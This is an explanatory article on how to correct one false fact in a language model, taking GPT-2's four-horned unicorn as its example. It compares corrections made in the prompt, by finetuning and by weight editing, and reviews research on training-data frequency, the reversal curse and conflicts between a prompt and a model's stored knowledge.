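# Correcting a single fact in a large language model: instructions, retraining and editing the weights

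## What it means to correct one fact in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and some of its answers to questions are false. Correcting a fact in such a model means getting it to give the right answer instead of one particular falsehood, without disrupting the rest of what it does. People can do this by adding the correction to the text the model reads before it answers, training the model further, or changing selected numbers inside it.

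A famous error about unicorns makes a good test case. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 and showed samples of its output. In one sample, GPT-2 continued a story from two sentences written by a person, in which a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 wrote that the scientist named the animals "after their distinctive horn", but began the next sentence with "These four-horned, silver-white unicorns". The technical paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, prints the same story and labels it as hand-picked from ten samples.

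The four horns look like a slip, because a writer who had decided on four would hardly have mentioned one distinctive horn a sentence earlier. Whether they count as an error is arguable, since this is a story, its human-written opening already had unicorns speaking English, and a writer may give an imaginary animal any number of horns. But such slips were common in GPT-2's output. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, went through GPT-2's text by hand and found its novel passages mostly well-formed but fairly often self-contradictory. OpenAI also warned of "world modeling failures", such as fires burning under water.

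### How a model arrives at a word

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 50,257 of them. For any stretch of text, the model computes how probable each of these tokens is as the next one. Radford and colleagues start from the standard formula, which makes the probability of a text $x$ of $n$ tokens a product of such predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

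Here $s_i$ is the token in position $i$, and each factor is the probability of that token given the tokens before it. To generate text, a separate step picks one token and appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text.

How that step picks matters for the unicorn. OpenAI used top-40 sampling, which McCoy and colleagues describe: keep the 40 highest-ranked candidates, rescale their probabilities so that they add up to one, and draw at random. An unlikely token therefore wins now and then, and every later token depends on it. "These four animals" is an ordinary way to begin a sentence, so the word "four" may have come up before the number of horns was in play, and "-horned" may then have followed as a passable continuation. (That is a guess. The printed story does not include the probabilities.)

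The same randomness makes a single answer poor evidence of what a model can do. The AI Weirdness blog post *All your questions answered* asked a later OpenAI model ten times how many legs a horse has. One answer was five. The other nine were right, but seven of them were strange, including one that said the horse's nose does not count as a leg.

The model calculates these probabilities using its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The text came from about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia. Nobody entered facts by hand. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it can answer from the weights alone. The prompt, or context, is the text it receives before it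 answers, including any instructions from the company operating it. GPT-2 could take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

Like most language models since, GPT-2 is a transformer, which means that it passes the text through a stack of similar layers, 48 in the largest version. For each token position the model keeps a running internal state, a list of 1,600 numbers. Attention, one part of a layer, brings in information from earlier positions, so that the state at "horned" can reflect the word "unicorns" in an earlier sentence. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running state:

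$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and MLP. The state at the last position, after the last layer, yields the probabilities for the next token.

One popular view is that the MLP weights act rather like a key-value memory, in which a pattern for "unicorn" goes in and associated information, such as the number of horns, comes out. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), who set out to reassess this view, point out that it attracts people who want to correct a model because changing the MLPs would then give control over the facts it generates. Researchers who try to locate a fact in a model, for instance by causal tracing (damaging the input and restoring internal states one at a time), usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (unicorn,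 number of horns, one). A correction changes the object that the model supplies for a given subject and relation.

### Lacking a fact and failing to use it

GPT-2 may have had no usable information about how many horns a unicorn has. A commenter in a Tildes forum thread, *Better language models and their implications*, argued roughly this, using the four-horned unicorn as evidence that the model learns which sequences of words are likely but nothing about what logically follows from what. Alternatively, GPT-2 may have had the fact but not used it in the sentence about four-horned unicorns. The singular "horn" just before is weak evidence for this.

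Researchers have since found ways to tell these cases apart. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights trivia questions. Each model answered each question six times, once using the most likely tokens and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a fact as missing if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared all six times. They then asked about the known facts again with different text around the question, and the models got between 4% and 24% of them wrong. The error rate was highest when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions, but the models made errors even when the added text only asked for factual, precise answers. With a prompt of that kind, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which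 is correct, to the Arctic fox.

They then tried a cheap remedy, an instruction at the top of the prompt to be entirely factual whatever was wrong with the text. It put right between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on model and setting, and about 1% to 3% of those on missing facts. The size of that difference is the main reason to take the distinction seriously. (A puzzle remains. Nearly the same instruction had set off some of the errors to begin with, and Simhi and colleagues report that other wordings of the remedy work just as well. Part of the benefit may come from changing the prompt at all.)

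*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no access to the weights. When a model gives a confident wrong answer, the tester rewords the question several times without adding hints. About ten versions are enough for a fairly stable verdict. If any version gets the right answer, the model has the fact but applies it inconsistently. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, the fact is probably absent or out of reach, and correcting the error is likely to require outside information or retraining. Further versions might still bring out a fact that the first ten did not, but they can't undo a right answer already given, so the share of facts that the test counts as inaccessible is an upper limit.

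None of this is a peculiarity of small or old models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to every question. They scored each question $q$ by the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

A model "encodes" a fact if $g(q)>0.5$ for at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing word. It "knows" the fact if $g(q)>0.5$ for all four ordinary questions. Two of these are backward questions, which give the object and ask for the subject. For the unicorn, a backward question would be "Which legendary animal has a single horn?"

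By these definitions, the strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning first, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. The definitions explain part of the gap, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. But the definitions alone would not make recall fail more often for facts from obscure pages. For Gemini-3-Pro, encoding fell only from 99.5% for facts from much-visited pages to 94.5% for facts from obscure ones, while direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%.

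Evidence from models' internal states also suggests that a model can have the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a scoring method that reads these states identified right answers better than any method based on the model's outputs. This held in all three models tested, with an average relative improvement of 40%. A model's confidence in a wrong answer does not show whether it lacks the right one, because *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes cases in which a model has the right answer but is highly certain of a wrong one.

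A model can also partly know a fact, giving the right answer some probability without clearly preferring it. *Does GPT-2 understand anything?*, a LessWrong post, describes prompting GPT-2 for the name of the current US president. One prompt mostly brought up Barack Obama, while with others the model wrote as if Donald Trump were president. The training text spanned several years and contained both names, and both had a fairly high probability whatever the prompt. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) has a category for such facts, where the right answer is only one of a few candidates.

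The unicorn could belong here or among the facts that GPT-2 had and failed to use. One story isn't enough to tell which, though asking the model about horns in ten different ways might be. If GPT-2 already had the fact, telling it that unicorns have one horn adds no new information. The reminder may still help by raising the probability of "one" in the text that follows, but the effect may not last three paragraphs into a story. Adding one more sentence to the training text would probably help even less if that text already contained many like it.

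### Three routes to a correction

The easiest way to correct a fact is to write the correction, such as "A unicorn has one horn," into the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. The sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so any effect lasts only while the sentence stays there. Someone has to add it again in each new conversation. An operator can do this automatically, though the sentence takes up some space in the prompt each time. This is also the only method available to ordinary users, who have no access to the weights.

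Finetuning, or training a finished model further, changes the model's weights. It runs the original training procedure on new text and usually changes many weights by small amounts. Developers mostly use it to change a model's general behaviour. For instance, OpenAI finetuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it would write reviews to match a given star rating. Correcting a single fact calls for a much narrower change, and nothing in the procedure limits the change to that fact.

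Weight editing tries to confine the correction to one fact. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) defines model editing as adjusting the weights to change a model's likely outputs about a specific fact or set of facts, and lists repairing a frequent error in the training data as one use. An editor who represents facts as triples picks a few weight matrices and computes the change that should turn (unicorn, number of horns, four) into (unicorn, number of horns, one).

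A correction made by editing or finetuning is stored in the model's weights, so it applies in every new conversation, without a reminder, until someone trains the model again or replaces it. It doesn't carry over to a successor that the developer trains from scratch. If the old error is still in the training text, the new model can learn it again.

### Five tests of success

Five checks test the correction. The most obvious is to ask the model how many horns a unicorn has, which is too easy a test by itself.

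| Test | What to ask | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | How many horns does a unicorn have? | One |
| Paraphrase | Write a news report on a herd of unicorns in the Andes and describe their heads. | One horn each |
| Implication | How many horns do three unicorns have between them? | Three |
| Unrelated fact left intact | How many horns did Triceratops have? | Three |
| Persistence | How many horns does a unicorn have? (in a new conversation, with no reminder) | One |

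Because the model samples its answers, each question has to be asked several times. The paraphrase here is deliberately a story because the original error appeared in one. *Locating and editing knowledge in LMs*, a forum post, expresses doubt that edits will survive this kind of change: a model with an edited fact about the capital of France may answer the plain question correctly but get the fact wrong in a chatty letter from the capital, because different words lead up to it.

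The implication test covers what researchers call ripple effects, the other facts that have to change when one fact does. *Humans are probably not a good benchmark*, a LessWrong post about what to require of an inserted fact, treats failure on this test as established by earlier work. The Triceratops question tests locality, the requirement that an edit leave unrelated answers unchanged. Asking about another horned animal is a stricter check than asking about the boiling point of water, because a clumsy edit might well make the model answer that every horned animal has one horn.

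Even without an experiment, we can predict that the methods will differ in whether a correction persists. A correction in the prompt lasts only if the operator repeats it, while a change to the weights should persist if it worked at all.

A tester needs to ask all five questions before the correction as well as after it. If GPT-2 already had the fact when it wrote about the four-horned herd in 2019, it would probably have answered the direct question correctly then. A right answer after the correction would therefore not show that anything had changed, and the news report from the Andes would be the more informative test.

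## How often the training text states a fact, and what one more sentence adds

If OpenAI had added the sentence "A unicorn has one horn" to GPT-2's training text, the effect would have depended on what the other 40 gigabytes contained about unicorns.

The training text probably already included many statements that unicorns have one horn, since this is common on the web. A correction that repeats the existing text adds almost nothing, so a right answer afterwards is weak evidence that the correction worked.

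A correction can also contradict most of the training text on a subject. When a misconception is popular, the model learns it from the many pages that repeat it, and the correction is meant to make the model agree with the minority of pages that are right.

The fact may also be newer than the training text. If its subject is new too, such as a company that opened last month, no earlier statement conflicts with the correction. But new facts often replace old ones. After a country elects a new president, the text still contains thousands of statements naming the previous one as president, which were true when written but now conflict with the correction. GPT-2 gave mixed answers about Obama and Trump because it was trained on text like this.

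### A model that matches frequencies

Some arithmetic shows how far apart these cases are. Imagine a model whose probability for an answer is exactly the share of statements in its training text that give that answer. (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) makes a similar simplification, using counts from the training text in place of the model's probabilities.) If $k$ out of $n$ statements about the unicorn's horns give the number as one, then $p=k/n$, and one more such statement raises $p$ by

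$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}-\frac{k}{n}=\frac{n-k}{n(n+1)}$$

| Earlier statements | Probability of "one" before | Probability of "one" after one more sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990 of 10,000 give one horn | 0.999 | 0.9990001 |
| All 10,000 give four horns | 0 | 0.0001 |
| None | Undefined | 1 |

When the correction repeats what the text already says, it raises the probability of the correct answer by about 0.0000001. The model would still answer wrongly about once in a thousand tries, and halving that rate would take another 10,000 correct sentences. When the correction contradicts 10,000 statements, the corrected answer gets a probability of about 1 in 10,001. The last row is unrealistic, because a real model whose training text never mentioned unicorns would still give some probability to "two", the number of horns most horned animals have.

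One reason to expect something like frequency matching is that training reduces $-\log p$ for the token that comes next in the text. Training raises the model's raw score for "one" by an amount proportional to $1-p$ each time the text has "one" at this point, and lowers it by an amount proportional to $p$ each time the text has another number. Over the whole text, these steps cancel when $k(1-p)=(n-k)p$, which gives $p=k/n$ again.

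In a controlled setting, real models come fairly close to matching the frequencies in their training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the right solution exactly 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59%, counting every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the right solution 48.8%, or 49.3% where both solutions were equally long. Models of up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. In a separate test with four consistent false solutions for every right one, the false solution was more probable in 90% of comparisons.

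So a truth can have a slight advantage over scattered errors, but in most of Krestnikov's tests it had none over a consistent falsehood. The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution, and Krestnikov has no firm explanation for it. If this carries over from arithmetic to unicorns, ten stray pages that give them two, three or five horns may have slightly less influence than their number suggests, while a misconception that everyone words the same way would have its full influence.

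### Where real training departs from the arithmetic

The factor $1-p$ also determines the size of the push from a single sentence. If the model already gives "one" a probability of 0.999, the push is 0.001. If it gives "one" a probability of 0.0001, the push is 0.9999, about a thousand times as large. In ordinary training, the 10,000 opposing statements undo this push. Finetuning on the correction alone leaves them out, so the probability of the corrected answer can rise well above 1 in 10,001.

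How far one more sentence shifts a model depends on the step size, which the developer chooses, and on how much other text is used in the same training step. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted single short texts while finetuning models on something else. The text was usually one of the eight samples in a batch, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. But three presentations of a surprising text, 20 training steps apart, were enough to measurably change one model's answers to other questions.

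The order of the text matters as well, because models forget. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo, an open model, from intermediate versions and slipped in passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. They showed a passage either once or ten times, with 100 training steps between showings, and the ten showings were either identical or paraphrased. Then they tracked the log probability $\ell$ of the right phrase in 1,800 test sentences. After each showing $\ell$ rose for several steps, because the training method spreads the effect of each batch over the steps that follow. Then it sank again. The researchers measured the share of the gain that was left $t$ steps after the last peak:

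$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

$R$ starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the gain is gone. Repeating identical text raised $\ell$ more than paraphrasing did, but the model forgot it faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about equal. Larger batches slowed the forgetting. A model with 7 billion weights gained more each time the text was shown than one with 1 billion. A model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. This suggests that a correction stated in a single sentence early in training will mostly have faded by the end, unless other text repeats it.

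The gains were also largest when the test used a sentence copied from the passage, smaller when it used a paraphrase of that sentence, and smallest when it used a conclusion that required combining several sentences. When the model was shown paraphrases of the passage instead, the gap between the copied sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared. A frequency matcher would have no such gap, because it counts every statement of the fact regardless of wording.

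### Studies that count documents

A trillion tokens is too much text for anyone to read, so researchers usually estimate how often it states a fact by counting the documents, or shorter passages, that mention both the fact's subject and its object. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for 2.1 terabytes of training text, using software that identifies the person, place or thing a name refers to. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

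They then asked trivia questions of models trained on that text. BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, got about 25% right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions weren't simply harder.

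To check that the documents caused the right answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice. The second time, they left out every document they had counted for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

The counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 10,000 might therefore mean about 3,300 statements of the fact. A page denying that unicorns have four horns would also add to the count for that claim, because the method counts any page where the names occur together.

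Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, came closest to measuring what one more sentence adds. They trained eight models of 172 to 432 million weights on the same Wikipedia text and counted sentences that mention both subject and object. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test was 26% to 33% for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79% to 89% for the rest. They fitted a curve for the probability of a right answer about a fact with $x$ sentences:

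$$F(x)=1-\left(L_0+\frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

The fit gave $L_0=0$ and $x_0=0.88$ for all the models. The exponent $\alpha$, which measures how efficiently a model learns, ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. With the highest value, the first sentence about a fact raises the probability of a right answer from 0.12 to 0.19. The sentence after the 10,000th raises it by about 0.0000035. This is more than the frequency matcher gains, though still far too little for any test to detect. (The curve is poor at the top end. It gives 0.62 for a fact with 1,000 sentences, whereas the model with the highest exponent got 85% of the frequent facts right.)

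In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested successive versions of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Across the languages, the logarithm of a fact's document count correlated with the probability of a right answer at $r=0.93$. For English, the best cutoff for predicting whether the model would recall a fact was 108 documents, which gave the right prediction for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well. Frequency predicts average recall over groups of facts much better than it predicts whether the model will recall any one common fact.

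Models also lose common facts during training. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had marked every mention of a person, place or thing, including pronouns. They tested a model with 1 billion weights every 20,000 steps. Even among facts that had come up more than 1,000 times since the previous test, the model went from a correct answer to a wrong one on 5.2%. It also learned 8% of the facts that had come up only 1 to 10 times. Overall, it still learned frequent facts better, and the number of passages mentioning both a fact's subject and its object predicted the model's accuracy better than the popularity of either.

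*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the more often a subject and object occur together in the training text, the better a simple linear rule can predict the object (Paris) from the model's internal state for the subject (France).

All this supports the same conclusion as the arithmetic: if thousands of documents already mention that a unicorn has one horn, another will make no visible difference. But thousands of documents don't guarantee a right answer every time, so GPT-2's mention of four horns doesn't prove that its training text stated the fact too rarely.

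### Learning a fact in one direction only

Even when a model learns a fact from a sentence, it may be able to use the fact only in the order the sentence states it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts about celebrities for each word order, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given a description from one of these, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the training text had put the name first, the model could give the description from the name 50% of the time, but it could almost never give the name from the description. The right name was no more probable than a random one. Changing the model size, the training settings and the amount of data didn't help.

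This seems to be because of the order in which the model is trained to predict words. "A unicorn has one horn" trains it to predict "one horn" after "unicorn", but not "unicorn" after "one horn", so the sentence may not help the model answer the backward question, "Which legendary animal has a single horn?"

Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They treat this as tentative because OpenAI hasn't published the training text and small changes to the question may alter the result. They also found that models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, which is a reason to correct it there.

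Later work has found ways around the reversal curse, but it still occurs with ordinary training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, pointed out that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. To counter it, they trained on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the finetuning data and got a model with 1 billion weights to answer 50% of backward questions, compared with almost none when it was finetuned on forward facts alone.

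*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. The researchers trained models on many facts stated in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relation was reversible, and on some facts stated in only one order. With ordinary next-token training, the models still scored close to 0% when tested on the one-order facts in reverse. Training models to fill in hidden words worked better. A Gemma model with 4 billion weights reached 45% accuracy on invented celebrities and 17% on nonsense words. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in a fact, accuracy fell back to zero, which fits the explanation above.

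They also compared the model's internal states for a fact and for its reverse. The two states were far apart, and a simple linear test could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The model appeared to have stored the fact and its reverse separately. If so, successfully correcting "unicorn, one horn" may leave "one horn, unicorn" unchanged.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. An Indian rhinoceros also has one horn, so a backward question has the unicorn as its answer only if it specifies a legendary animal. Web text about unicorns surely mentions the horn before the animal in many places, so the reversal curse is a bigger problem for new facts than for this one.

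### The need for varied wording

A model can also memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained a GPT-2-style model on the biographies from scratch, then finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

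With one biography per person, the model learned the text almost word for word but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times did no better. With five biographies per person, differently worded and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five differently worded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order gave only 41%, so both changes mattered.

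To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, a classifier could rarely identify the employer before the word immediately preceding it. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the earlier details, as in "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the name doesn't supply those details. When the model had been trained on varied, shuffled biographies, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

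These models were trained only on the biographies, so their failure probably overstates the problem for a model trained on the whole web. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies for some people made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one. Including questions and answers in the original training text, instead of adding them later, also raised accuracy to 86.6% with a single biography per person.

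Evidence from more natural text is at least partly consistent with this. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's successful changes was repeating the full name instead of using "he" or "she". Gottesman and colleagues found that the frequent facts their model got right had more often appeared with both subject and object named explicitly than those it got wrong. Calderon and colleagues found in 2026 that strong models encode nearly all the facts tested but often fail to recall the obscure ones. That also fits, though it does not show that lack of variety is the cause.

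A developer who wants to teach a model a new fact should therefore write it in many ways and in both orders. Synthetic document finetuning does this on a large scale by training a model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat one claim as true. The web already states the fact about the unicorn in such varied ways.

### Restoring a truth and implanting a falsehood

Researchers mostly use invented or false claims, such as a government on Mars, music by Uriah Hawthorne or the biographies of 100,000 people who don't exist, because a model can't already have learned them. Any right answer on the test must therefore come from the experiment. The unicorn correction instead restores a truth that the model has probably seen thousands of times in training, and there are good reasons to think that this works differently.

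The effect of one more text depends partly on how unexpected it is. Sun and colleagues added 1,320 texts to training one at a time, each containing one of 12 keywords, and looked for the keyword in answers to unrelated questions. After a model had learned a text that connected joy with the colour vermilion, it also gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. A keyword spread to other answers if its probability in the text was below about 0.001 before training, and hardly spread otherwise. This held for three families of models, though the researchers could not explain why.

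By this measure, a false statement that unicorns have four horns could well spread to what the model says about other animals. A true statement should do little damage because the model already gives it a high probability, but for the same reason it teaches the model little. For facts the model gives a low probability, Sun and colleagues found that putting intermediate explanations before the keyword reduced the spread by a median of 50% to 75%, depending on the model, and the model still learned the text.

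The rest of the training text also supports a truth. Pages about unicorns mention "the horn" in the singular, and in stories, hunters carry off one horn from each animal. An implanted falsehood, such as that unicorns have four horns, conflicts with these passages. If a model can't be made to apply that falsehood in every context, it doesn't follow that restoring the single horn would fail too, and it may be much easier.

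This advantage comes from agreement with the training text, and truth by itself may add very little, as Krestnikov's consistent false rules suggest. Where a popular misconception dominates the text, the true sentence is surprising and conflicts with most other pages. In that case, experiments with implanted falsehoods are a fairly good guide to what a correction can do. They are a much poorer guide for a slip like GPT-2's, where the model probably had the right number of horns available but wrote another.

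## Experiments that put the correction in the prompt

A correction in the prompt has to compete with what the model learned from thousands of training documents, but it doesn't have to outnumber them. Most experiments on this have the same design. The researcher asks a question with nothing else in the prompt and records the answer. The researcher then asks again, adding a statement that contradicts that answer, and counts how often the model follows the statement and how often it repeats its first answer.

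The statement that researchers put in the prompt to contradict the model's stored knowledge is usually false, because falsehoods are easy to produce in bulk. For a model that answers "one" when asked how many horns a unicorn has, the researcher would write a passage in which unicorns have four. If the model then answers "four", the prompt has overridden its stored knowledge, and a true correction could presumably do the same.

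A common way to sum up the results is the memorisation ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, defined as

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses that repeat the original answer and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute from the prompt. The ratio ranges from 0, for a model that always follows the prompt, to 1, for a model that never does. It excludes responses that give neither answer.

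### Altered names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues finetuned a model, T5, to answer questions with the help of a passage, then tested it on passages in which they had replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but T5 still answered that the country fought Germany. T5 kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a general set of questions, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news articles. The share also rose with the size of the model, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion on questions like those in the training set.

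These figures have often served as evidence that models ignore their prompts, but most of the stubbornness concerned questions that the finetuning had drilled. For the Natural Questions model, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and only 1.5% on test questions whose answers never came up in finetuning. (Adding altered passages to the training set brought the first figure down to 2.6%.)

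The passages were also unconvincing. If someone replaces "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such leftover details showed models the text had been altered. They asked eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, for an answer and background supporting it. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer even when shown its own background text. This left between 3,787 and 9,544 questions per model from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works.

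The models, especially the three commercial ones, tended to keep their answers when the passages had altered names. When the passages were fluent, the models almost always switched to the passage's answer. When the prompt contained two passages that both contradicted the memorised answer, the ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8%, depending on the model. A hand check of 50 cases in which a model kept its answer found that most involved either common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't clearly contradict the answer.

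The result changed when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the old answer. With one passage on each side, the ratio was between 43% and 65%. Even with two passages against the old answer and one for it, GPT-4's ratio was 50%. The order of the passages could also have a large effect. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the ratio was 33% when the passage supporting the old answer came first and 83% when it came last. A correction is therefore most likely to work when nothing else in the prompt repeats the error.

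### True corrections from real documents

The experiments most like correcting a fact are those in which the model starts out wrong and the prompt is right. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model had answered incorrectly, then gave that model a real document containing the right answer. They mainly tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B on six question sets, with between 1,185 and 7,007 usable questions for each combination of model and set.

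The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, but they did not always replace it with the right one. On average, Llama 2 gave the right answer 77% of the time and a new wrong answer 21% of the time. The memorisation ratio would be only about 2% here, even though Llama 2 failed in more than a fifth of cases. Misreading the document was a much bigger problem than ignoring it. A one-sentence correction such as "A unicorn has one horn" may work better than these documents because it leaves less to misread.

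In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, a model answered Beyoncé when asked who headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner but also mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. To test whether such mentions caused these errors, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, Llama 2 then kept 12% of its wrong answers, up from 0.4%.

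This result suggests leaving the error out of the correction. "A unicorn has one horn" may work better than "A unicorn has one horn, not four", although the experiment did not compare sentences like these. The result also suggests putting the correction before the point where the model writes the error.

### What the instructions and wording change

The instructions in a prompt can determine whether a model uses the information in the prompt or what it has already learned. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, put the same contradictions into five kinds of task and tested five open models and GPT-5.2. Contradictions made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. When told to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned.

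The reverse instruction didn't fully work either. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time if the accompanying passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if an implausible passage contradicted it, and 33.7% if a plausible one did. Sun, Bai and Dredze also tried to make the passages more effective, and found that repeating a passage worked about as well as adding an explanation of why it differed from what the model had learned. An operator with room in the prompt might therefore state a correction twice.

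*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier results disagreed because they came from three different situations. In the first, the model is given only the contradicting text; in the second, that text competes with the model's own answer; and in the third, the instructions name the source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested 450 PopQA facts in the first two situations and 100 in the third, contradicting each fact with a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film.

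| Model | Followed the sentence when it came alone | Followed it after first giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When DeepSeek had first given its own answer, it then gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time.

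The middle column shows what happens when someone corrects a chatbot after it has answered. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 95% of the facts about obscure subjects but only 71% of those about famous ones. This resistance depended on the model having actually answered in an earlier turn. When the prompt only claimed that it had, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time. A user who wants to correct a famous fact may therefore do better to start a new conversation with the correction than to dispute an answer the model has already given.

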